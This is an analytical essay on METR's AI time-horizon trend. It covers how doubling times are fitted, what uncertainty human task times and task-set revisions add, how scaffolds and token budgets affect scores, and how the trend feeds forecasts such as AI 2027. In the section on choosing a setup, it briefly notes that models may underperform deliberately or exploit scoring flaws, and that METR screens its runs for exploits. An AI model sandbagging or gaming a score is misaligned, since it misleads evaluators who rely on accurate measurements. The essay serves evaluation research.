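Each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm, so b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time in years. With x for the dates, y for the log horizons and bars for averages, the fitted slope is

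b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

If an error multiplies every model's horizon by the same number, it adds the same amount to every y and to ȳ, so the line moves up or down but its slope, b, doesn't change. For example, in a January 2026 post on the method's limits, METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise its estimates of task length by about 25% on average. If the increase were 25% at every task length, every horizon would also rise by 25% and the doubling time would stay the same.

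An error in a single model's horizon changes the slope, especially if the model is near the start or end of the period. Suppose seven models come out a year apart and their horizons double every seven months. If the last model's measured horizon is twice its true value, the fitted doubling time falls to 6.6 months. If the fit includes only the last three models, it falls to 5.4 months.

METR calculates the uncertainty in the doubling time with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the horizons and the trend on each sample and takes the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times as the interval. For the long trend, which METR put at 196 days in January 2026, the interval is 162 to 223 days. For the trend since 2023 on the original tasks, it is 129 to 211 days.

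These intervals show how much the doubling time might change with a different set of tasks drawn in the same way. They don't cover errors in the human times, the choice of curve or the choice of period.

Individual models have wide intervals too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, even though the later model was obviously more capable. It also says that the trend is visible over several years. Overlapping intervals are weaker evidence of a problem than they look, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers both models' horizons. METR's January post notes that this makes the errors in comparisons between models a bit smaller.

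### The success curve

In METR's logistic curve, doubling a task's length always reduces a model's log odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, whose slope could vary but which could never decrease. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty and allowed for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. On all 12 of the study's measures, both versions predicted results on held-out task families better than a METR-style fit, though the advantage was small for many individual models.

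The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so in METR's task set a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, counted as 3.3 doublings.

The new curve mostly changed the horizons of models that METR had put at 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. One of these models is GPT-4, the starting point for trends since 2023. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 4.6 months. If GPT-4's horizon had been 7 minutes, the doubling time would be 5.2 months.

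Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. Their method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's log horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of ability on its task set even where its conversion to minutes is poor. In that case the steady rise is real, but "twice the task length" means less in the flat region than outside it.

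METR tried about a dozen alternative curves in a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions. Some used the same slope for every model, some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and some averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5, and reasonable alternatives lowered METR's estimate by up to 35%. Most other models' horizons changed less, so the choice of curve affects the slope of the trend. Lowering only Opus 4.6's horizon by 35% would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 from 4.6 to 5.0 months. The mistaken penalty that METR removed in March also affected the slope, because it had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

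Fitting a straight trend line on a log scale also assumes that growth is exponential. If it isn't, the doubling time is only an average for the period. METR found that an exponential trend fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that several plausible growth curves fit the data too similarly to tell apart. This matters more for forecasts than for the average rate so far.

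### Human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people's attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and the trend, which widened the models' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

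ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the human times for the long tasks would be too short, because the people who did the easy tasks would have taken longer on them. METR would then have underestimated both the horizons of recent models and the rate of growth.

METR's January post argues that even errors that vary with task length have little effect, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were overestimated twofold relative to the shortest, only one of those doublings would be false. This argument supports the long trend well but is weaker for recent years. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 doubled 6.5 times, and losing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time by 18%.

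The longest tasks also have the least reliable human completion times. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them; the rest are estimates. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Random errors in the listed task times can also bias the horizons. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, which makes the best models look better than they are. In its March post, METR first checked this by capping every task at eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. It then added random noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly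 affected models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of 70 days, about a third of the doubling time on their own tasks. Uneven errors in the human task times may explain much of the difference. Those times were annotators' estimates of how long engineers who already knew the code would take, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low, especially for the easy tasks.

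Suppose a newcomer needs 20 minutes to understand the code before making any fix. A 5-minute fix then takes 25 minutes, and a two-hour fix takes 140. If annotators leave out those 20 minutes, improving from the first task to the second looks like going from 5 minutes to 120, or 4.6 doublings. With the 20 minutes included, the same improvement is only 2.5 doublings. Leaving out the same 20 minutes from every task therefore makes progress look nearly twice as fast. The estimated doubling time would stay the same only if the annotators misjudged every task's length by the same percentage.

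### The task set

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and changed the definitions or human times of 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161.

The new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
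|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The revision added about 0.8 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Roughly four fifths of that came from lowering GPT-4's estimated horizon, so progress since 2023 looks faster largely because the starting point was revised down. GPT-4's estimate may have changed so much because it lies in the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small change in success rates can change the estimated horizon a lot.

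METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time lies within the original interval of 129 to 211 days. However, that interval describes the variation one would expect from entirely new tasks, and the two sets share most of theirs. The models also differed, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. (Moving to different test software had a relatively small effect.)

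The long trend stayed at 196 days, but this doesn't independently confirm the seven-month figure, because the 2025 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 still fix the beginning of the line. GPT-4 is closer to the middle of the longer period, where lowering a model's horizon has less effect on the slope. The fit became slightly less linear.

By May 2026, METR was warning that Time Horizon 1.1 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues uses harder tasks, on which the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. METR again scored difficulty by how long people took to complete the tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the new tasks are far longer than any in the earlier set, and some are more open-ended.

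The resulting doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between Time Horizon 1.1's estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This is good evidence that fast growth continued on harder tasks, but it doesn't by itself show that progress sped up or slowed down in 2026.

Combining horizons from the two task sets would be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best public models had 27 hours nine months later, which would give a doubling time of nearly eight months. But a steady doubling every 3.6 months up to 27 hours would put the best models of February at about 5 hours. The new tasks may be harder than old tasks of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high, as METR's own checks suggested. The 3.6-month estimate can be right in either case, provided that METR measures old and new models on the same scale.

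Extending that scale is getting harder. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Many of the people whose completion times METR needs may also fail tasks that are hard enough to challenge the models.

### The time window

Both versions of METR's task set give shorter doubling times for later periods. With the original tasks, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 165 from 2023 and 109 from 2024. With Time Horizon 1.1, the figures are 196, 131 and 89 days. People can therefore quote seven, four or three months from essentially the same plot. Newsroom America gives four months as the original plot's finding, while Kwa and colleagues reported about seven.

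The agreement between the two task sets is fairly good evidence of a real acceleration. On Time Horizon 1.1, the interval for the trend since 2023 ends at 161 days, and the interval for the long trend begins at 162. With the original tasks, the two intervals overlap heavily. The evidence for acceleration also depends on the weakest measurements at both ends, which are the short tasks for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the long tasks with estimated human times. Removing both the short tasks and the pre-2023 models shortened Kwa and colleagues' doubling time from 207 to 172 days, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the period.

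Estimates for a single year are much less stable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's later fit to models since 2024, still with the original tasks, gave 109 days. An average over both years should not be shorter than the figure for either one, so part of the difference must come from models released after August, such as Claude Opus 4.5, or from differences in the models and end points used.

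The newest model often has the least certain horizon and the most influence on a short trend. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. The task set has few tasks near 12 hours and none over 30, so the upper end is an extrapolation beyond the longest task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

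A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in this version are all public. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, and on two others it rose from 25% to 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, since the model is especially good at optimisation problems.

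The next table shows how each value for Claude Opus 4.6 would change the doubling time, counting from GPT-4 in March 2023 or from o3 in April 2025.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours, lower end of the interval | 5.4 months | 7.1 months |
| 7.2 hours, private tasks only | 5.0 months | 5.4 months |
| 7.6 hours, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 5.0 months | 5.2 months |
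| 12 hours, METR's estimate | 4.6 months | 3.9 months |
| 66 hours, upper end of the interval | 3.5 months | 2.0 months |

This calculation exaggerates the uncertainty. It keeps the older model's horizon fixed, although the two models share some errors, and it leaves out the models in between, which a fitted line would use. The columns still differ greatly. Over three years, even the extreme values give a doubling time of 3.5 to 5.4 months, but over ten months the same uncertainty is enough to turn an apparent acceleration into a return to the old seven-month trend.

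### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR compared horizons on nine benchmarks from other fields, including mathematics contests, science questions, computer use and self-driving. In software and reasoning, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use are far shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about once every 20 months, so doubling times varied about tenfold between fields.

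On some benchmarks, human time predicts difficulty too poorly for a doubling time to mean much. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2026 study of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should be a decent stand-in for hours of work. METR does not explain this result in its January post.

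When success depends only weakly on task length, small changes in scores move the horizon a lot. With METR's curve and a slope of 1, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 45% to 55% multiplies the horizon by 1.5. With a slope of 0.1, the same gain multiplies it by 55, so an analyst could report almost six doublings for a model that had barely improved.

METR's November results also depend heavily on whether a program can check the answer. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time does not describe progress on work that a program cannot check, and METR has no comparable trend in human hours for such work.

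Nathan Witkin objects in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic, although people share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks are mostly self-contained and clearly specified, and they require no prior knowledge of a project. According to the January post, AI developers also train their models extensively on automatically graded tasks, so a benchmark made of such tasks is likely to overestimate performance in real work. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

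METR's author still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, a reply that *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* also cites. If a model's horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, both horizons double at the same rate. This defends the growth rate, but it doesn't address the objection that the hours on the chart don't describe what a model can do in a job. It also assumes that the ratio stays constant. Training on automatically graded tasks could widen the gap, and models would then improve more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

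Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Even large ratios need not affect the doubling time, but Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

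This challenge is more serious because it concerns the growth rate. But the extrapolated horizons came from converting Epoch AI's capability index into hours, not from METR's direct measurements. Four months is also only about one doubling at METR's current rate, so a twofold error at either end could hide the growth completely or make it look twice as fast.

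## Differences in how models are prompted, equipped and run

A benchmark score depends on the model and on the test setup, including the prompt, the tools and how much computing each attempt can use. Researchers call the work of choosing this setup elicitation, because it is meant to bring out what a model can do. If testers put more of this work into newer models than older ones, the trend partly measures their extra effort.

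### GPT-3's formatting failures

METR's stand-in for GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench partly because it wrote commands in the wrong format. On those tasks a model works through a scaffold, the software that runs its commands and returns the results. METR's scaffold recognised a command only if the model put it between tags in angle brackets that named the tool. Kwa and colleagues print part of a run in which the model, just after a reminder of this format, wrote a list of tool names, each followed by an arrow and a command, which the scaffold couldn't read.

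This run would have failed even if the software had accepted arrows, because the task involved editing a Python script and the model's commands create a text file, wait ten seconds and quit. The zero therefore reflects failures of both format and skill.

Formatting errors alone can also keep a score at zero. If a model formats only half of its commands correctly, and a task takes ten correct commands in a row, its success rate can't exceed 0.1%, however well it understands the task. The effect is smaller if the software lets the model retry a failed command.

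### Uneven effort across METR's models

METR ran most of its original models on a basic scaffold that carries out one command at a time. OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview seemed to struggle with using tools and acting on feedback, so METR gave them different scaffolds. In o1's scaffold, Triframe, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands using the plan and three without it, and rates all six twice. Triframe then runs the highest-rated command.

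METR also spent two to three engineer-weeks on the setup for o1, and about as long on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models got minor changes at most. The two models that got the extra work came out in 2024, late in a series that starts in 2019, so it probably raised the later part of the trend line. But the net effect on the long trend is probably small, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 came out later without the extra work. A trend fitted only to models since 2024 is more sensitive to these differences in setup work.

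Because some early models have been withdrawn, outside researchers can no longer check whether METR's stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are better than the originals. If they are, the early points are too high and the trend understates growth.

GPT-4 almost caused the same difficulty. In a footnote to its January 2026 release, METR says it ran a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the enlarged task set with its old test software, before OpenAI retired the model. Most later models ran on the new software. On the original tasks, switching to the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270 minutes. The doubling time between those two models, released 18 months apart, is 3.6 months with the old software and 3.3 with the new. On the enlarged task set, the three models METR ran on both had almost the same horizons with each, so using both probably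 had little effect on the results.

### Prompt and answer format

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small test on 15 customer-service tasks, in which only the agent strategy changed between runs. The score gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tripled with a strategy that adds worked examples to the prompt. This is weak evidence, because Sonnet's score rose from 73% to 87% when the researchers reran one configuration unchanged.

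A prompt can also require a model to answer without written reasoning. Under this restriction, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems. It solved 51% when the prompt repeated each problem several times, although the repetition added no information. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to gain measurably from this kind of padding. The same prompt can therefore help new models and do nothing for old ones, which would make progress look faster.

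A time horizon measured without written reasoning would not be comparable with METR's. METR's scaffolds let a model plan in writing before each command, so METR's time horizons include any gain from that planning.

### Scaffold and tools

Many people suspect that METR's general-purpose scaffolds hold models back compared with commercial coding products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. (Some of the commercial products' failures turned out to be formatting problems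 too, because the scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained spaces or line breaks. METR rescored them.)

Other benchmarks show much larger differences. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a gain of that size would multiply a time horizon by about 1.5.

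*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve web searches and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. That figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

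METR's result probably doesn't extend to benchmarks where nobody has tuned the scaffold. METR now chooses a scaffold for each new model using a separate set of practice tasks, so its defaults should be hard to beat. Its preliminary runs also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 does better with Triframe.

A scaffold that helped every model equally would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But Starace found that on the harder tasks, Opus gained more from structured scaffolds than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted before collecting data that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Changing the scaffold can also change the order of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of the same models varied from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

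### Computing budget

The limit on tokens has the clearest effect on a growth rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports 80% time horizons on a set of cybersecurity tasks. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

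AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a person. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it affects newer models most because only they could finish those tasks. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated network, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because the longest task in the set took 12 hours when AISI described the set in May 2026. AISI also reported then that, without the lower limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. A tight limit delays saturation, but the resulting trend describes only what models can do within that limit.

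In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept the scaffold the same and gave larger budgets to six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, 12 problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
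| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for the two programming benchmarks were already large, which may be why raising them helped so little. METR similarly found that quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed the model's time horizon. On HealthBench, though, even a 600-fold increase in the budget made almost no difference.

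These gains come from multiple submissions as well as longer work on each answer. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A problem with a single correct answer counted as solved if any submission was right, so the scores are closer to pass@k than to ordinary accuracy. In half of the runs, models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

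A larger token budget would probably change older models' zeros less than it changes newer models' scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* says that until late 2025 extra tokens rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested also stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. Giving a large budget only to new models is therefore a smaller error than it seems, at least where older models have already stopped improving. Giving every model a small budget can hide much of the recent progress, even though it looks fairer.

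Cost is not always the obstacle. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

### Further training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, including finetuning, tools and better prompts. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. The gain was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Finetuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

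Kwa and colleagues cite a doubling time of six to ten months for the compute used to train leading models. At that rate, a fivefold gain corresponds to 14 to 23 months. An old model tested without later techniques could therefore look a year or two weaker than the same model with them. The conversion is rough because the review ran no experiments of its own and each technique helps with some tasks more than others.

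DeepSeek-R1's large lead over DeepSeek-V3, described earlier, is more direct evidence of what further training can add, although R1's written reasoning explains part of it. Whether such a gain counts as elicitation is partly a matter of definition. Most people would call it progress in models when a developer trains and releases a new version, but elicitation when an evaluator finetunes an old model to use a tool, even if the training is similar. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may explain the faster growth since 2024, but warn that this could be a one-time boost.

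### Better tools for the newest model

Suppose four models are released eight months apart. With simple tools, each model has twice the time horizon of the one before it. Better tools double the newest model's horizon. The table gives the horizons in minutes and the doubling time fitted to each column.

| Month of release | Simple tools for all | Better tools for the newest only | Better tools for all, equal benefit | Better tools for all, newer models benefit more |
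|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 38 |
| 16 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 95 |
| 24 | 120 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Doubling time | 8.0 months | 6.2 months | 8.0 months | 6.0 months |

If only the newest model gets the better tools, the doubling time falls from 8.0 to 6.2 months. If every model got the tools and benefited equally, it would return to 8.0 months. But if the oldest model gained nothing and newer ones gained progressively more, as in the last column, the doubling time with those tools really would be about six months. An analyst with only the third column's results would have to retest the older models to tell which is true.

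### Choosing a setup for old and new models

Using one fixed setup for every model shows how much better models have become at working with that setup. This is the easiest comparison to interpret, but a scaffold designed for current models may require skills that old ones lack, and one simple enough for GPT-3 could limit new models. For tracking trends, McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same protocol and comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. The results show the budget at which each model stops improving.

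Measuring what people could get out of each model with enough effort requires testing each one with the setup that works best for it, which is close to METR's current procedure. The comparison is fair only if evaluators put similar effort into every model, but they have little reason to spend weeks on one that nobody uses any more.

Retesting old models with new tools helps separate progress in models from progress in tools, but the result may depend on which tools the analyst holds fixed. The newest model's horizon is 16 times the oldest model's in the last column of the table but only 8 times with simple tools, so the models alone account for either four doublings or three.

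Light finetuning tests only whether a model could do the task if it could operate the test software. GPT-3's stand-in could be trained on correctly tagged commands from unrelated tasks, so that it learns the format without learning how to solve the test. (Finetuning to predict emergence, by contrast, trains the model on the task itself.) If the model then wrote valid commands and still solved nothing, its zero would be much better evidence of low ability.

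None of these methods guarantees that the score reflects what the model can do. A model may underperform, deliberately or not, or it may earn points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Either would distort the trend if it became more common in newer models. METR uses software to search its runs for exploits, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

Retesting old models is often impossible because developers withdraw them. This is partly why METR's January 2026 update left out so many of them. Finetuning is even harder to arrange because it requires the model's weights or a developer that offers finetuning as a service.

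GPT-2 is still available, but its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is too short for METR's scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues worked around the context limits of modern models by replacing the earlier part of a long run with a summary written by the model. GPT-2 would probably write poor summaries, and the instructions and latest output would still have to fit in its context window. Shortening the instructions enough to fit could change the task.

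The problem is easier to prevent than to fix later. Evaluators can run old models on new tasks while those models are still available, as METR did with GPT-4 and o1-preview.

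## From doubling times to forecasts

If a quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach a target:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A work month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long. The base-2 logarithm of 6.2 is about 2.6, so horizons would have to double 2.6 more times to reach that length. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about 9 months, until around September 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take 18 months, until about June 2028.

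### Errors in the level and in the rate

If the true horizon is half of 27 hours, models need one more doubling, which delays the forecast date by 3.6 months. If the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the delay is more than nine months. The difference grows with the distance to the target. For a target of one work year, about 2,000 hours, a twofold error in the current horizon still shifts the date by 3.6 months, but a twofold error in the doubling time shifts it by 22 months.

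Errors in METR's human completion times affect the estimated level of AI time horizons more than their growth rate. The 2.3-fold error in horizons that ErnestScribbler considered would shift the forecast date for a one-work-month horizon by about four months, and the resulting change in the doubling time would shift it by at most about one month. The larger disagreement over the growth rate, with doubling times ranging from 3.6 to seven months, comes mainly from which years and tasks an analyst includes.

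Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and forecast a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, as quoted in the forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, 7.4 doublings short of one month. At seven months per doubling, horizons would reach one month in mid-2029. Ignoring METR's change of tasks, they have since grown by about 4.8 doublings in 21 months, compared with the three expected at that rate. This extra growth alone brings the forecast forward by about a year, and projecting the faster rate brings it forward by another nine months.

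The post's author objects to treating such a date as the arrival of human-level AI, because human-level AI should be able to do any intellectual task a person can, including inventing important new ideas. In its January post on the method's limits, METR says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. A trend on such tasks may not hold for work that nobody expected models to do soon.

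### Three shapes of growth

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each one takes r times as long as the last, and the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table starts from 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, and gives the months until models reach each target.

| Target | Doublings | Each 10% shorter | Steady | Each 10% longer |
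|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 2.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| One work year | 6.2 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Ten work years | 9.5 | 23 | 34 | 53 |

For the nearest target, the shape of the curve hardly matters. For the furthest, it changes the answer by two and a half years.

If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings take 10 × T, or 36 months, where T is the length of the first doubling. The curve then reaches an infinite horizon in November 2029, whatever today's horizon is. Growth could instead level off at a ceiling, in which case models would never reach a target above it.

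There are arguments for expecting the trend to bend in either direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can often share a month-long project, but it makes little sense for them to share the debugging of one failing test. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by handing pieces to one another, so their time horizon would no longer limit the projects they could take on. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress unless AI takes over enough of the research.

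Past data would settle the matter only if the early measurements were good. Suppose three models are released a year apart. The second has a horizon of one hour, and the third has a horizon of four hours. The first scores zero, which shows only that its horizon is below 40 minutes.

| First model's true horizon | Doublings in each year | Growth | Forecast for the fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1, then 2 | speeding up | 64 hours |
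| 15 minutes | 2, then 2 | steady | 16 hours |
| 4 minutes | 4, then 2 | slowing down | 8 hours |

Each row's forecast assumes that the pattern continues, so the number of doublings doubles again, stays the same or halves again. All three histories fit the results, but their forecasts differ eightfold because of a number that the test could not measure.

METR's short tasks give its early models finite horizons, but the curve's shape also depends on the unit, which is the time tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty rises little with task length. If a model series improved steadily, its horizon would rise quickly through that stretch and then seem to slow down. Nobody yet knows where the next flat or steep stretch lies beyond 27 hours.

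### AI 2027 and the AI Futures model

The best-known forecast built on time horizons is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues for how AI might develop up to 2027 and beyond. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

The scenario's timelines model forecasts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extends METR's trend to the horizon such a system would need. This method gave substantial weight to a curve like the one in the first column of the table, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last.

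The blogger titotal criticized this choice in 2025, arguing that neither theory nor METR's data justified the curve and that it forces an early date almost regardless of the starting horizon. The second point is mathematically correct. It means that the forecast comes mostly from the assumed rate of speed-up, which is the hardest quantity to estimate from a short record, although this doesn't make the curve wrong. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some of titotal's points helped the forecasters develop a replacement model, which they say they had already largely restructured.

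That replacement, the AI Futures model, forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its main input is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The original version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require.

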